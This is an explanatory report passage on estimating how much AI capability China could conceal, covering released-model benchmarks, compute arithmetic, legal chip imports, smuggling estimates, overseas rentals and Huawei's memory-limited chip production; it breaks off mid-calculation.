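# How much AI capability could a rival state conceal?

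## What does it mean to bound a hidden AI capability?

Bounding a hidden AI capability means working out the most that a state could have achieved in AI without revealing it. Governments want to know this because advanced AI affects military power and cyber operations, and because a state that accepts limits on its own AI will want to know whether its rival is keeping to the same limits. Outside analysts cannot see the hidden system, but they can see, at least in part, the specialised chips, buildings, electricity and researchers needed to build it, as well as the rival's published papers and the models its companies release. Some of this evidence tightly limits how much capability the rival could be hiding, while some barely limits it at all.

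China is the usual example because most public evidence concerns it. An analyst in Beijing assessing the United States would do the same arithmetic on a much larger stock of hardware. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to the *AI chips* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such hardware.

### Released models set a floor

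In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI models, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download. CAISI (2026) concluded that it trailed the best publicly released US models by about eight months. On the tests DeepSeek had picked, the lag looked closer to two months. CAISI's figure has a good claim to be preferred, because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that no developer could have trained on. Still, the gap between the two estimates shows how much the measurement of even a rival's visible capability depends on who chooses the tests.

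In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the leading systems of Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests, after months in which US policymakers had been reassured by estimates of a six-to-twelve-month gap. The headline overstated China's position, since Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one general index that month and had slipped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). CAISI also attached a wide margin of error to its preliminary score for the model's cyber skills, which was based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Still, Kimi K3 was a hidden capability for some period before its release, and an analyst who assumed then that the best public Chinese model was the best Chinese model would have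 been wrong.

A released model therefore gives a lower bound on what the rival can do, but not an upper bound. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) quotes Carlos Perez, a security director, who says that China operates models outsiders cannot test and that the true gap between American and Chinese models may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. An unreleased Chinese model can only make the true gap smaller. The gap is larger if American developers are holding back something better, or if public tests overstated the Chinese models' abilities.

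The floor could also stop rising if a state stopped releasing its best models. *China's Mythos Moment*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, sketches three ways Beijing might handle a Chinese equal of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. In one, the model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and foreigners hear only rumours. The scenario is fictional but draws on a Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's best models. If releases ended, the last public model would become a less useful guide each month, and outsiders would have to rely on the ceiling, which comes from inputs. Releases also reveal little about those inputs. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models.

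### Chips, training and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor built for the large-scale parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the standard reference, and Huawei's Ascend 910C is a leading Chinese counterpart. Developers use these chips for training, which creates a model by processing vast amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. They also use them for inference, which means running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A secret programme needs training to have a capability at all and inference to use it at any scale.

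The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training run's size is its total FLOP, and a chip's speed is its FLOP per second. Chips run faster when they store each number less precisely, using fewer bits. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that, as a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the speed. Developers have moved from 32 bits down to 16, 8 and sometimes 4.

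Countries own mixtures of chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. The usual method, given in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, is to divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

### From chips to effective compute

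One formula connects the hardware to the size of a training run and, more loosely, to what the resulting model can do:

**effective compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time × algorithmic efficiency**

"Chips" means the number of chips working on this one run, which is the national stock multiplied by the concentration share, the fraction of the stock that the state devotes to the run. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* cites the analysis firm SemiAnalysis's view that peak numbers "are almost never reached in real-world workloads". Algorithmic efficiency is a multiplier for better methods, set to 1 in some reference year. If new methods reach the same capability with half the FLOP,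 the multiplier becomes 2.

The physical terms have all contributed to past growth in training compute. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an analysis that attributes about 40% of that growth to more chips, 27% to faster chips and 33% to longer runs.

Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Each has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose the operators achieve 35% utilisation and train for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

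100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.35 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

If algorithmic efficiency is 1, the effective compute is the same number. If the methods are twice as efficient as the reference year's, it is 6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, although the chips have done no extra work and drawn no extra power.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run it had on record, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The example cluster would need about 165 days to match it. But Epoch AI also estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, so a run of that size does not stay at the frontier for long. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has a capacity that Epoch AI estimates at 1.5 million H100e. If all of it could work on one job at the same utilisation as the example cluster, it would finish the cluster's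 100-day run in about a week.

Converting an H100e count to FLOP can go wrong because the count is based on 8-bit speed, and the rival may train in 16-bit arithmetic. The H100's 8-bit speed is about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. An analyst who multiplies a rival's 100,000 H100e by the 8-bit speed gets 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is right only if the rival trains in 8-bit arithmetic. For a 16-bit run, the analyst should use 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for each H100e. This works for most chips because peak speed usually falls in proportion as the number of bits rises.

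### Three things a state can hide

A state can conceal the existence of some chips, what it uses known chips for, or the methods it runs on them. Each form of concealment affects a different part of the formula and leaves different traces.

Uncounted chips raise the first term. A state might smuggle them in, make more at home than outsiders believe, or hold back a stockpile. Chips are physical objects with few manufacturers, so analysts have something to count.

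A state could secretly use chips that inspectors already know about, and a count of its chips would not detect this. For example, a publicly known data centre that supposedly serves chatbots might spend three months training a model for an intelligence service. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors would have to account for what known data centres do and, separately, establish that no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how the accounting might work. A data centre keeps a register of its jobs, inspectors check the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a forbidden training run.

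A secret run could use only a small share of a country's computing power, which makes hidden capability hard to bound from outside. The run in the 100-day example uses 240 million chip-hours, less than 3% of the 8.76 billion that a country with a million H100s has in a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) points out that who owns computing power and who uses it are separate questions, so ownership records alone can't rule out such a run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* observes that much of the world's stock is used by someone other than the top laboratories. Diversion is harder than the percentage suggests because the chips have to work together, and 3% of the hours spread thinly over the whole country is a poor substitute for one large cluster. Without access to the registers, though, a cautious analyst has to allow for a high concentration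 share.

Secret methods change only the last term. A team that finds a way to train the same model with a third of the FLOP needs no new building or import licence, and the method may fit in a few pages. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification even assuming inspectors have physical access, and a state watching from abroad has less evidence than those inspectors would.

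### Hard bounds and 90% intervals

Inputs yield two sorts of ceiling, and confusing them is an easy way to end up overconfident.

A hard bound is a limit that a rival cannot exceed if certain physical or accounting premises are true. For example, 100,000 H100s running for 100 days cannot perform more than about 8.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 16-bit arithmetic, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. A secret method may change what those operations achieve, but it cannot raise the limit. The bound fails if a premise is false, such as if the rival has 150,000 chips or uses 8-bit arithmetic, which would double the limit.

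Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This means Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the true figure lies in that range, so the upper end is not a maximum. If that judgement is sound and the remaining 10% splits evenly between the two sides, there is a one in twenty chance that the true figure is above 1.6 million.

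Legal sales are easier to estimate, but they too must mostly be inferred. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that chip companies seldom disclose exact numbers, and most of the intervals in its sales data span a factor of about two. Sometimes only one bound is well supported. For Amazon's Trainium chips, Epoch AI regards the large data centres that house them as "a robust floor" on the number made, but its central estimate depends on indirect evidence.

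In practice, a bound on hidden capability combines hard limits with soft estimates. The peak speed of a chip and the number of seconds in a year are hard limits, but the number of chips is usually estimated as a range. If any term in the calculation is an estimate, the product is also an estimate. A government that plans for the worst case can use the top of every range, but it should not describe the result as something the rival cannot exceed.

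### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Epoch AI itself calls H100e "an imperfect proxy", because it compares specifications on paper. It ignores memory, networking and software.

To illustrate the problem, ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two imaginary countries that each own 2 million H100e. The first has about 1.55 million chips, with the best of them tightly linked in a few data centres. The second has about 7 million chips, most of them weak. Its chips sit idle more often, waiting for memory. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, moves 3.2 terabytes per second to and from its high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory attached to AI chips), compared with 8 for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The second country must also split each job across more chips, and traffic between chips is slower than traffic within one. ChinaTalk concludes that the second country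 cannot train the next generation of frontier models at all. A thought experiment can't support so strong a conclusion, but it is hard to dispute that the second country's compute is less useful for training.

Software also affects how much a chip can do. AMD's MI355X has one and a half times the memory of Nvidia's B200 but falls behind at high throughput because its software needs more work, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*. SemiAnalysis also reported in *Articles* that the inference performance of DeepSeek V4 improved a hundredfold within 26 days, too quickly for new chips to explain much of the gain.

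Omissions that make a ceiling too low are more dangerous than those that make it too high, because a ceiling that is too high still holds. Treating an Ascend as the matching fraction of an H100 probably overstates what a Chinese cluster can do in training, and counting chips that have left the factory but are not yet running also makes the ceiling too high. However, an H100e count can make the ceiling too low because it leaves out Blackwell chips' ability to calculate in 4-bit arithmetic at roughly twice their 8-bit speed. It can also miss growth in the capacity to run models. Epoch AI found that over one year, the world's capacity for inference by AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times.

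### Why effective compute predicts capability only roughly

Even a perfect figure for effective compute would not say what a hidden model can do. (The word "effective" needs some care in any case. In a comparison of Huawei with Nvidia, Epoch AI uses it for chip performance multiplied by production volume, with no allowance for algorithms.)

An AI model's capability varies by domain. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's general index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and it set a record in mathematics, but it trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports. Two training runs of equal size can produce models with different strengths, and a government worried about cyberattacks cares most about hacking ability. Baker and colleagues warn that even a proven limit on training operations may not address the danger that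 prompted it. The amount of training needed for a given capability also falls as efficiency improves, and according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, smaller and cheaper models "will quickly match today's frontier".

A rival can also use distillation, training its model on the outputs of a stronger one and so gaining some of the benefit of computing power that somebody else paid for. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of doing this to American models on a large scale, The Korea Times reported, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on such extraction. These accusations come from one side of a rivalry, but if they are even partly right, Chinese models can do more than China's own FLOP would suggest, and an upper bound based only on Chinese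 chips is too low. Because distillation requires a stronger model to copy, it probably does more to help a rival approach the known frontier than to help it secretly pass that frontier.

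## How many foreign chips could go uncounted?

Many of the chips that China can use are foreign. Chinese developers buy them legally, buy them from smugglers, or rent time on them in other countries. Analysts can estimate legal purchases through the end of 2025 to within about 25%. But the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggled chips is more than five times the bottom, and the highest published figure for rented chips is about 13 times the lowest.

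### Legal imports

The American companies Nvidia and AMD supply nearly all of China's legal imports of AI chips, and their published accounts show roughly how much they earn there. Dividing that revenue by the price of a chip gives an estimate of how many were sold. This became easier after the US restricted sales of the most powerful chips in October 2022. Nvidia then designed weaker versions for the Chinese market, so sales of those versions are a good measure of what China bought.

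ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, counted the purchases model by model, largely from Epoch AI's sales data:

| Chip | Period of legal sale | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
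| Nvidia H20 | late 2023 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | various | 36,000 | 22,000 |

The total is just over 460,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. Most of the uncertainty is about the A100. Nvidia sold that chip worldwide before the controls began, and China's share of those sales is partly guesswork.

H20s make up three quarters of the chips but less than half of the H100e. The H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its contemporary, the H200, but it moves data to and from memory very quickly. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running trained models. The table therefore understates how many copies of a model these chips could run.

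The count leaves out some legal purchases. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional panel on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, points to Nvidia's L20 and L2 chips, which fall just below the export-control limits, but says sales have been fairly small. Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful than the H200, may become a larger omission. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of them at a combined list price above $35 billion, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which carries Reuters reporting from November 2026. These cards may not all be delivered, but any that are will be missing from a count that stops in 2025.

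### The H200 in 2026

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began considering licences to sell the H200 to China. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same arithmetic speed, so each one counts as about one H100e. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included a 25% tariff, independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the volume sold to US customers for domestic use. Chinese companies had already ordered more than 2 million, according to *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA* on ServerNews, a Russian trade site relaying Reuters. With that demand, legal imports could have more than doubled within months. But Beijing, which wants its companies to use Chinese chips, held most of the H200s back.

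Published figures for how many chips got through vary. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that Chinese approvals could let in more than 400,000. The Information, a technology publication, reported in July that the approvals might cover fewer than 200,000. CNA reports that by November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission.

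Nvidia's accounts provide a check on the report of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. On 17 November the company disclosed $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and announced that it had stopped these shipments, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The revenue covers all licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H200. At about $27,000 each, the price ServerNews gives, it amounts to at most about 89,000 H200s. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would cost about $16 billion, nearly seven times as much. Nvidia may have booked most of them in earlier quarters or not booked them yet, or the two anonymous sources behind the Hong Kong figure may be wrong.

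The Hong Kong stockpile matters more for a ceiling estimate than the chips already delivered. If the report is right, the stockpile holds about 600,000 H100e, more than all of China's legal imports from 2020 to 2025. The chips can't train anything while they sit in a warehouse, but they are already on Chinese territory, and Beijing could let them into the mainland whenever it chose. A cautious estimate would add about 100,000 H100e to the stock in use and treat the rest as a reserve.

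Beijing's reluctance also upset a forecast by Erich Grunewald, an analyst of chip smuggling. He expected China to acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. (The B300 belongs to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after Hopper.) He expected about 60% of this to come from legally imported H200s, about 25% from Huawei's Ascends, and the rest from smuggling and Ascends made abroad through proxies. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100e, his H200 share comes to about 480,000 chips, several times what seems to have reached the mainland. If only 100,000 H200s arrived and everything else went as he expected, China would have acquired about 170,000 B300-equivalents, just inside the bottom of his interval. Releasing the Hong Kong stock would bring the total back above his central figure.

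### Counting the known smuggling cases

A smuggled chip appears in its maker's accounts as a sale to somewhere other than China, such as Singapore or Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) therefore estimates the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. One estimate is based on chips diverted from the legal supply chain outside China, and the other on smuggled chips resold inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip is both diverted and resold, so the two estimates should be about the same.

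The diversion estimate starts from 12 cases that prosecutors or journalists made public, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The smallest involves a college student with six chips. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up nine tenths of the total.

Epoch AI estimates that the Supermicro case involved about 141,000 H100e. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker with conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers, but that prosecutors give a specific amount for only one batch that went to China, worth at least $510 million, in the spring of 2025. Prosecutors also allege that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction ended up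 in China. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the value of the servers that reached China.

One defendant, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty and the third defendant is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The company is not a defendant. Prosecutors say that before a US inspection, Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them. Counting boxes and stickers alone would not have revealed that anything was missing.

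The Megaspeed case, at about 111,000 H100e, involves chips missing from an inventory. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, but Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000 are. Epoch AI's estimate of how many reached China ranges from zero to all 50,000. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported that the US government put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026, after an investigation that began in 2024, and that the company says it complies with export law. The same month, Bloomberg reported a gap of about 50,000 chips between deliveries to Megaspeed and what Nvidia had told US authorities, according to a timeline in LB.ua's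 *Bloomberg* (2026). This is probably the same gap, so adding it to the total would count the chips twice.

### How the detection rate drives the total

The known cases could overstate smuggling, because some allegations are false and some diverted chips never arrive. Hao Global, a Texas company, bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of Nvidia chips, but prosecutors estimate that only about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. To allow for errors in the reporting, Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of what the sources allege is accurate.

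A much larger adjustment raises the estimate to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of diverted computing power has been detected, with a median of 25%, though one of its footnotes gives the upper figure as 60%. No one has measured this rate. Epoch AI used tax evasion and corporate fraud as reference points, citing detection rates of 25% and 33% respectively. It expects better detection than in some other illicit trades because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments.

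A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on that guess. Take the middle of each range for the two big cases and leave the other ten as they stand:

- Supermicro: 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000 H100e
- Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 ≈ 56,000 H100e
- the other ten cases: about 30,000 H100e

These add up to 192,000, and the 80% accuracy discount reduces them to about 153,000. Dividing by the detection rate gives the total:

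| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI estimated diversion with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times, each time drawing every uncertain quantity at random from its range. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate, as in the table, reproduces nearly all of that spread, so better information about individual cases would narrow the interval only slightly.

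The total is also sensitive to single discoveries. If the Supermicro scheme had stayed secret and the assumed rate had stayed at 25%, the same arithmetic would give about 275,000 H100e, less than half as much. The median for 2025 in ChinaTalk's own simulation rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro news.

A new case may mean that smuggling is more common than analysts believed, or that investigators are catching a larger share of it, so it may not always justify a higher estimate. Since the Supermicro indictment, Taiwan has indicted nine people over smuggled B300s and US authorities have arrested a technology executive in California over $300 million of Nvidia servers, Tom's Hardware reports. An analyst who adds these cases while holding the detection rate at 25% multiplies each by four, which is hard to justify if they came to light because enforcement improved.

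### Estimating the black market in China

Epoch AI estimates resale by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell banned chips, one of which described a single order of 2,000. Based on such reports, Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, with typical sales of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year per vendor. For example, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 a year. Epoch AI then raises the result because it thinks roughly a fifth of smuggled chips go straight to users without a broker. The resale estimate comes to about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

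The headline estimate of 660,000 H100e comes from averaging random draws from the diversion and resale estimates, with more weight on diversion. Averaging narrows the interval to between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The narrower interval makes sense if the two estimates err independently, since a mistake in one will often offset a mistake in the other. But they may not be independent, because some of the chips the Financial Times found on sale in China in 2025 may be the same ones that appear in the Supermicro indictment, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

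Another way to combine the estimates is to assume that one of them is right but that we don't know which. The upper end of the interval would then be between 1.6 million and 2.3 million, depending on the weight given to each estimate. A government planning for the worst case should probably use that higher range.

Prices give a rough check on whether smugglers are meeting demand. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on mainland China's unofficial market in late October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. The price increase makes a large hidden supply unlikely, but it can't be used to estimate how many chips were smuggled, because demand was also growing quickly.

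### How far the estimates share data

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the earliest of the three main estimates. Grunewald and Tim Fist calculated there that smugglers had brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI later compared the three in H100e:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
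| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | takes over the CNAS estimate | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | none | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
| Both years | none | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

The three estimates overlap substantially, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure for 2024 and a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI uses CNAS's vendor numbers and sales volumes for its resale estimate. Both ChinaTalk and Epoch AI draw on the Financial Times investigation and the Supermicro case. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates are off in the same direction. Epoch AI's diversion estimate depends least on CNAS, but it depends heavily on two cases.

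Much of the disagreement between ChinaTalk and Epoch AI is about which chips smugglers carried. Epoch AI's total is about 23% higher than the combined CNAS and ChinaTalk figure by chip count, but 47% higher in H100e, because Epoch AI thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, was the most widely available model on the black market, and the Supermicro indictment also mentions it, so Epoch AI's estimate of the mix looks like the better guess.

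ChinaTalk's total has two arithmetical quirks, though neither changes the result much. It counts each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100e, although according to Epoch AI about a third of them were older A100s, each worth less than a third as much. This adds about 37,000 H100e to the total. ChinaTalk also calculates its interval by adding the two years' low ends together and their high ends together, which makes it too wide unless the errors in both years are in the same direction.

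The usefulness of smuggled chips in a secret training run depends partly on whether anyone can maintain them. Nvidia would not service a cluster built from them, and ChinaTalk considers it unclear how well other engineers could keep one running. The House Select Committee on the CCP asserts that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained models on restricted Nvidia chips.

### One rack in Shanghai

In late November 2026, news outlets around the world reported that Blackwell chips had turned up in a Chinese data centre. Some reports made the discovery sound like a breakthrough, including Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data center linked to Alice Huang*, which described it as the first documented evidence that advanced Nvidia chips had reached a Chinese data centre despite US restrictions.

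The original Bloomberg report, which The Straits Times carried as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, makes the narrower claim that it presents the first evidence of Blackwells at a Chinese data centre with ties to Megaspeed and its founder, Alice Huang. Bloomberg found the evidence in loan documents, which showed that Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a rack of Nvidia hardware as security for a loan of 96 million yuan. The lender's filing gave a serial number. Bloomberg entered it into a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had built the rack and that the model matched one holding 72 Blackwell Ultra chips. A second company had listed one other Blackwell server at the site, along with 32 servers containing H200s.

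Bloomberg could not establish how the rack got to China, and it has no evidence that Megaspeed sent it. At 2.5 H100e per chip, the rack amounts to about 180 H100e, less than 0.03% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling, so it barely changes the total. But the discovery makes it somewhat more plausible that Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. It is also physical evidence against the claim by Nvidia's chief executive that such racks, which can weigh more than 1.5 tonnes, are too big to smuggle.

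The same report shows how a shipment can appear in trade data under a false description. In May 2025 the company that listed the H200 servers received a cargo worth $11 million, flown from Malaysia to Shanghai. The customs document described the goods as storage chassis, but the product code was the one for computing servers and the unit price was $264,108, far too much for a chassis. At that price the shipment contained about 42 units. An analyst with access to trade records could search for other such mismatches, though a more careful smuggler would also change the code and the price.

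### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company can also rent chips in Malaysia, Japan or the United States without taking possession of them. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates the amount rented at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e.

She reaches her upper figure by elimination. Chip companies sold about 20 million H100e from 2022 to the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out computing power leaves about 16 million. Removing what the leading US laboratories use leaves 11 million, and sorting through the remaining unidentified Nvidia customers brings the total available for rent to about 9 million. China could reach that figure only if every other customer in the world rented nothing. If the sales estimates are right, the figure is close to a hard upper limit on China's rentals at the end of 2025, but it is nearly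 worthless as an estimate of actual use.

The lower figure is the sum of rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the truth is probably near it, if the reports are accurate. That seems a little low, because some deals must have gone unreported. ChinaTalk started from a similar list of known projects and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. Its list includes a large cluster that Oracle is building for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor. ChinaTalk's median is about 1.03 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Even the lower of the two central figures would match Epoch AI's median for smuggling.

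ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use this capacity for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between China and the foreign site. This argument is weak because the chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with one another, which they can do if they share a building, however far away the engineers are. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that Alibaba has trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asia and that ByteDance is deploying about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. At 2.5 H100e each, those chips would give ByteDance alone 90,000 H100e.

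Rented chips are poorly suited to a secret state programme. Their owner powers and repairs them and bills for their use, so it knows how many chips the customer uses and for how long. If an intermediary signed the contract, the owner may not know who the customer is, but it can still cut off access at any time. Renting probably helps a secret programme more indirectly, because each commercial job that a Chinese company moves to rented chips in Malaysia frees chips in China, where no foreign owner can monitor their use.

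Governments have not had access to what the owners know. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department used to advise that export rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to its customer. A company that needed no licence had no reason to report the customer. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their capacity served Chinese companies, and none would answer.

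The department reversed course in November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide a Chinese-headquartered company with more than a set amount of computing power. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to get their own licence. Suppliers must also ask data centres about their customers, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if a data centre refuses to answer, the law presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. The licence applications should give Washington its first official count of large Chinese rentals early in 2027.

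Smaller rentals will stay out of that count. The limit equals the peak output of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and it applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres. A company that rented 700 H100s at each of 100 unconnected sites could use 70,000 without crossing the limit, though not as a single cluster.

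## How many chips could it make at home, and what is the total?

Chips made in China do not appear in Nvidia's accounts or on a foreign data centre's bills, so analysts estimate their number from the parts used to make them. Most of this work concerns Huawei, whose Ascend chips provide more than three quarters of the computing power China gets from chips of its own design.

### The parts of an AI chip

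An AI chip does its arithmetic on a logic die, a piece of silicon that a factory prints dozens at a time on a disc called a wafer. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it, each a pile of memory dies with vertical wiring running through it. In the last step, packaging, a factory mounts the logic dies and the stacks on a shared base, where thousands of fine wires connect them. Huawei gets logic dies from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and got many earlier ones from TSMC in Taiwan. Its HBM has come mostly from Samsung in South Korea. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only recently begun to produce HBM in volume.

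Every finished chip needs a fixed set of parts. An Ascend 910C needs two logic dies and eight HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes each, so:

**finished 910Cs = packaging yield × the smaller of (logic dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)**

Suppose Huawei has ten million good dies but only 800,000 memory stacks, and each chip needs eight stacks. It can finish at most 100,000 chips, even if packaging yield (the share of assembled chips that work) is 100%. More dies would not help. An analyst who knows the supply of the scarcest part can therefore calculate the maximum output without knowing anything about the other parts. That maximum holds if the parts count is right and Huawei does not change the design.

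### From memory stacks to finished chips

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), identifies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the scarcest part. It estimates that China obtained 13 million foreign HBM stacks, mostly before US controls on HBM took full effect at the end of December 2024. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls and that deadline. At eight stacks per chip, the 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

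That figure assumes that every stack went into a working 910C. In a 2026 study of Huawei's chip roadmap, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks and that 80% of packaging attempts succeed. It then calculates how much of the stockpile was left at the start of 2026. The calculation also includes the older Ascend 910B. Most versions of that chip carry four 16-gigabyte stacks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

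- Stacks that reached Huawei: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million
- Stacks in finished chips: 300,000 910Bs × 4 + 610,000 910Cs × 8 ≈ 6.1 million
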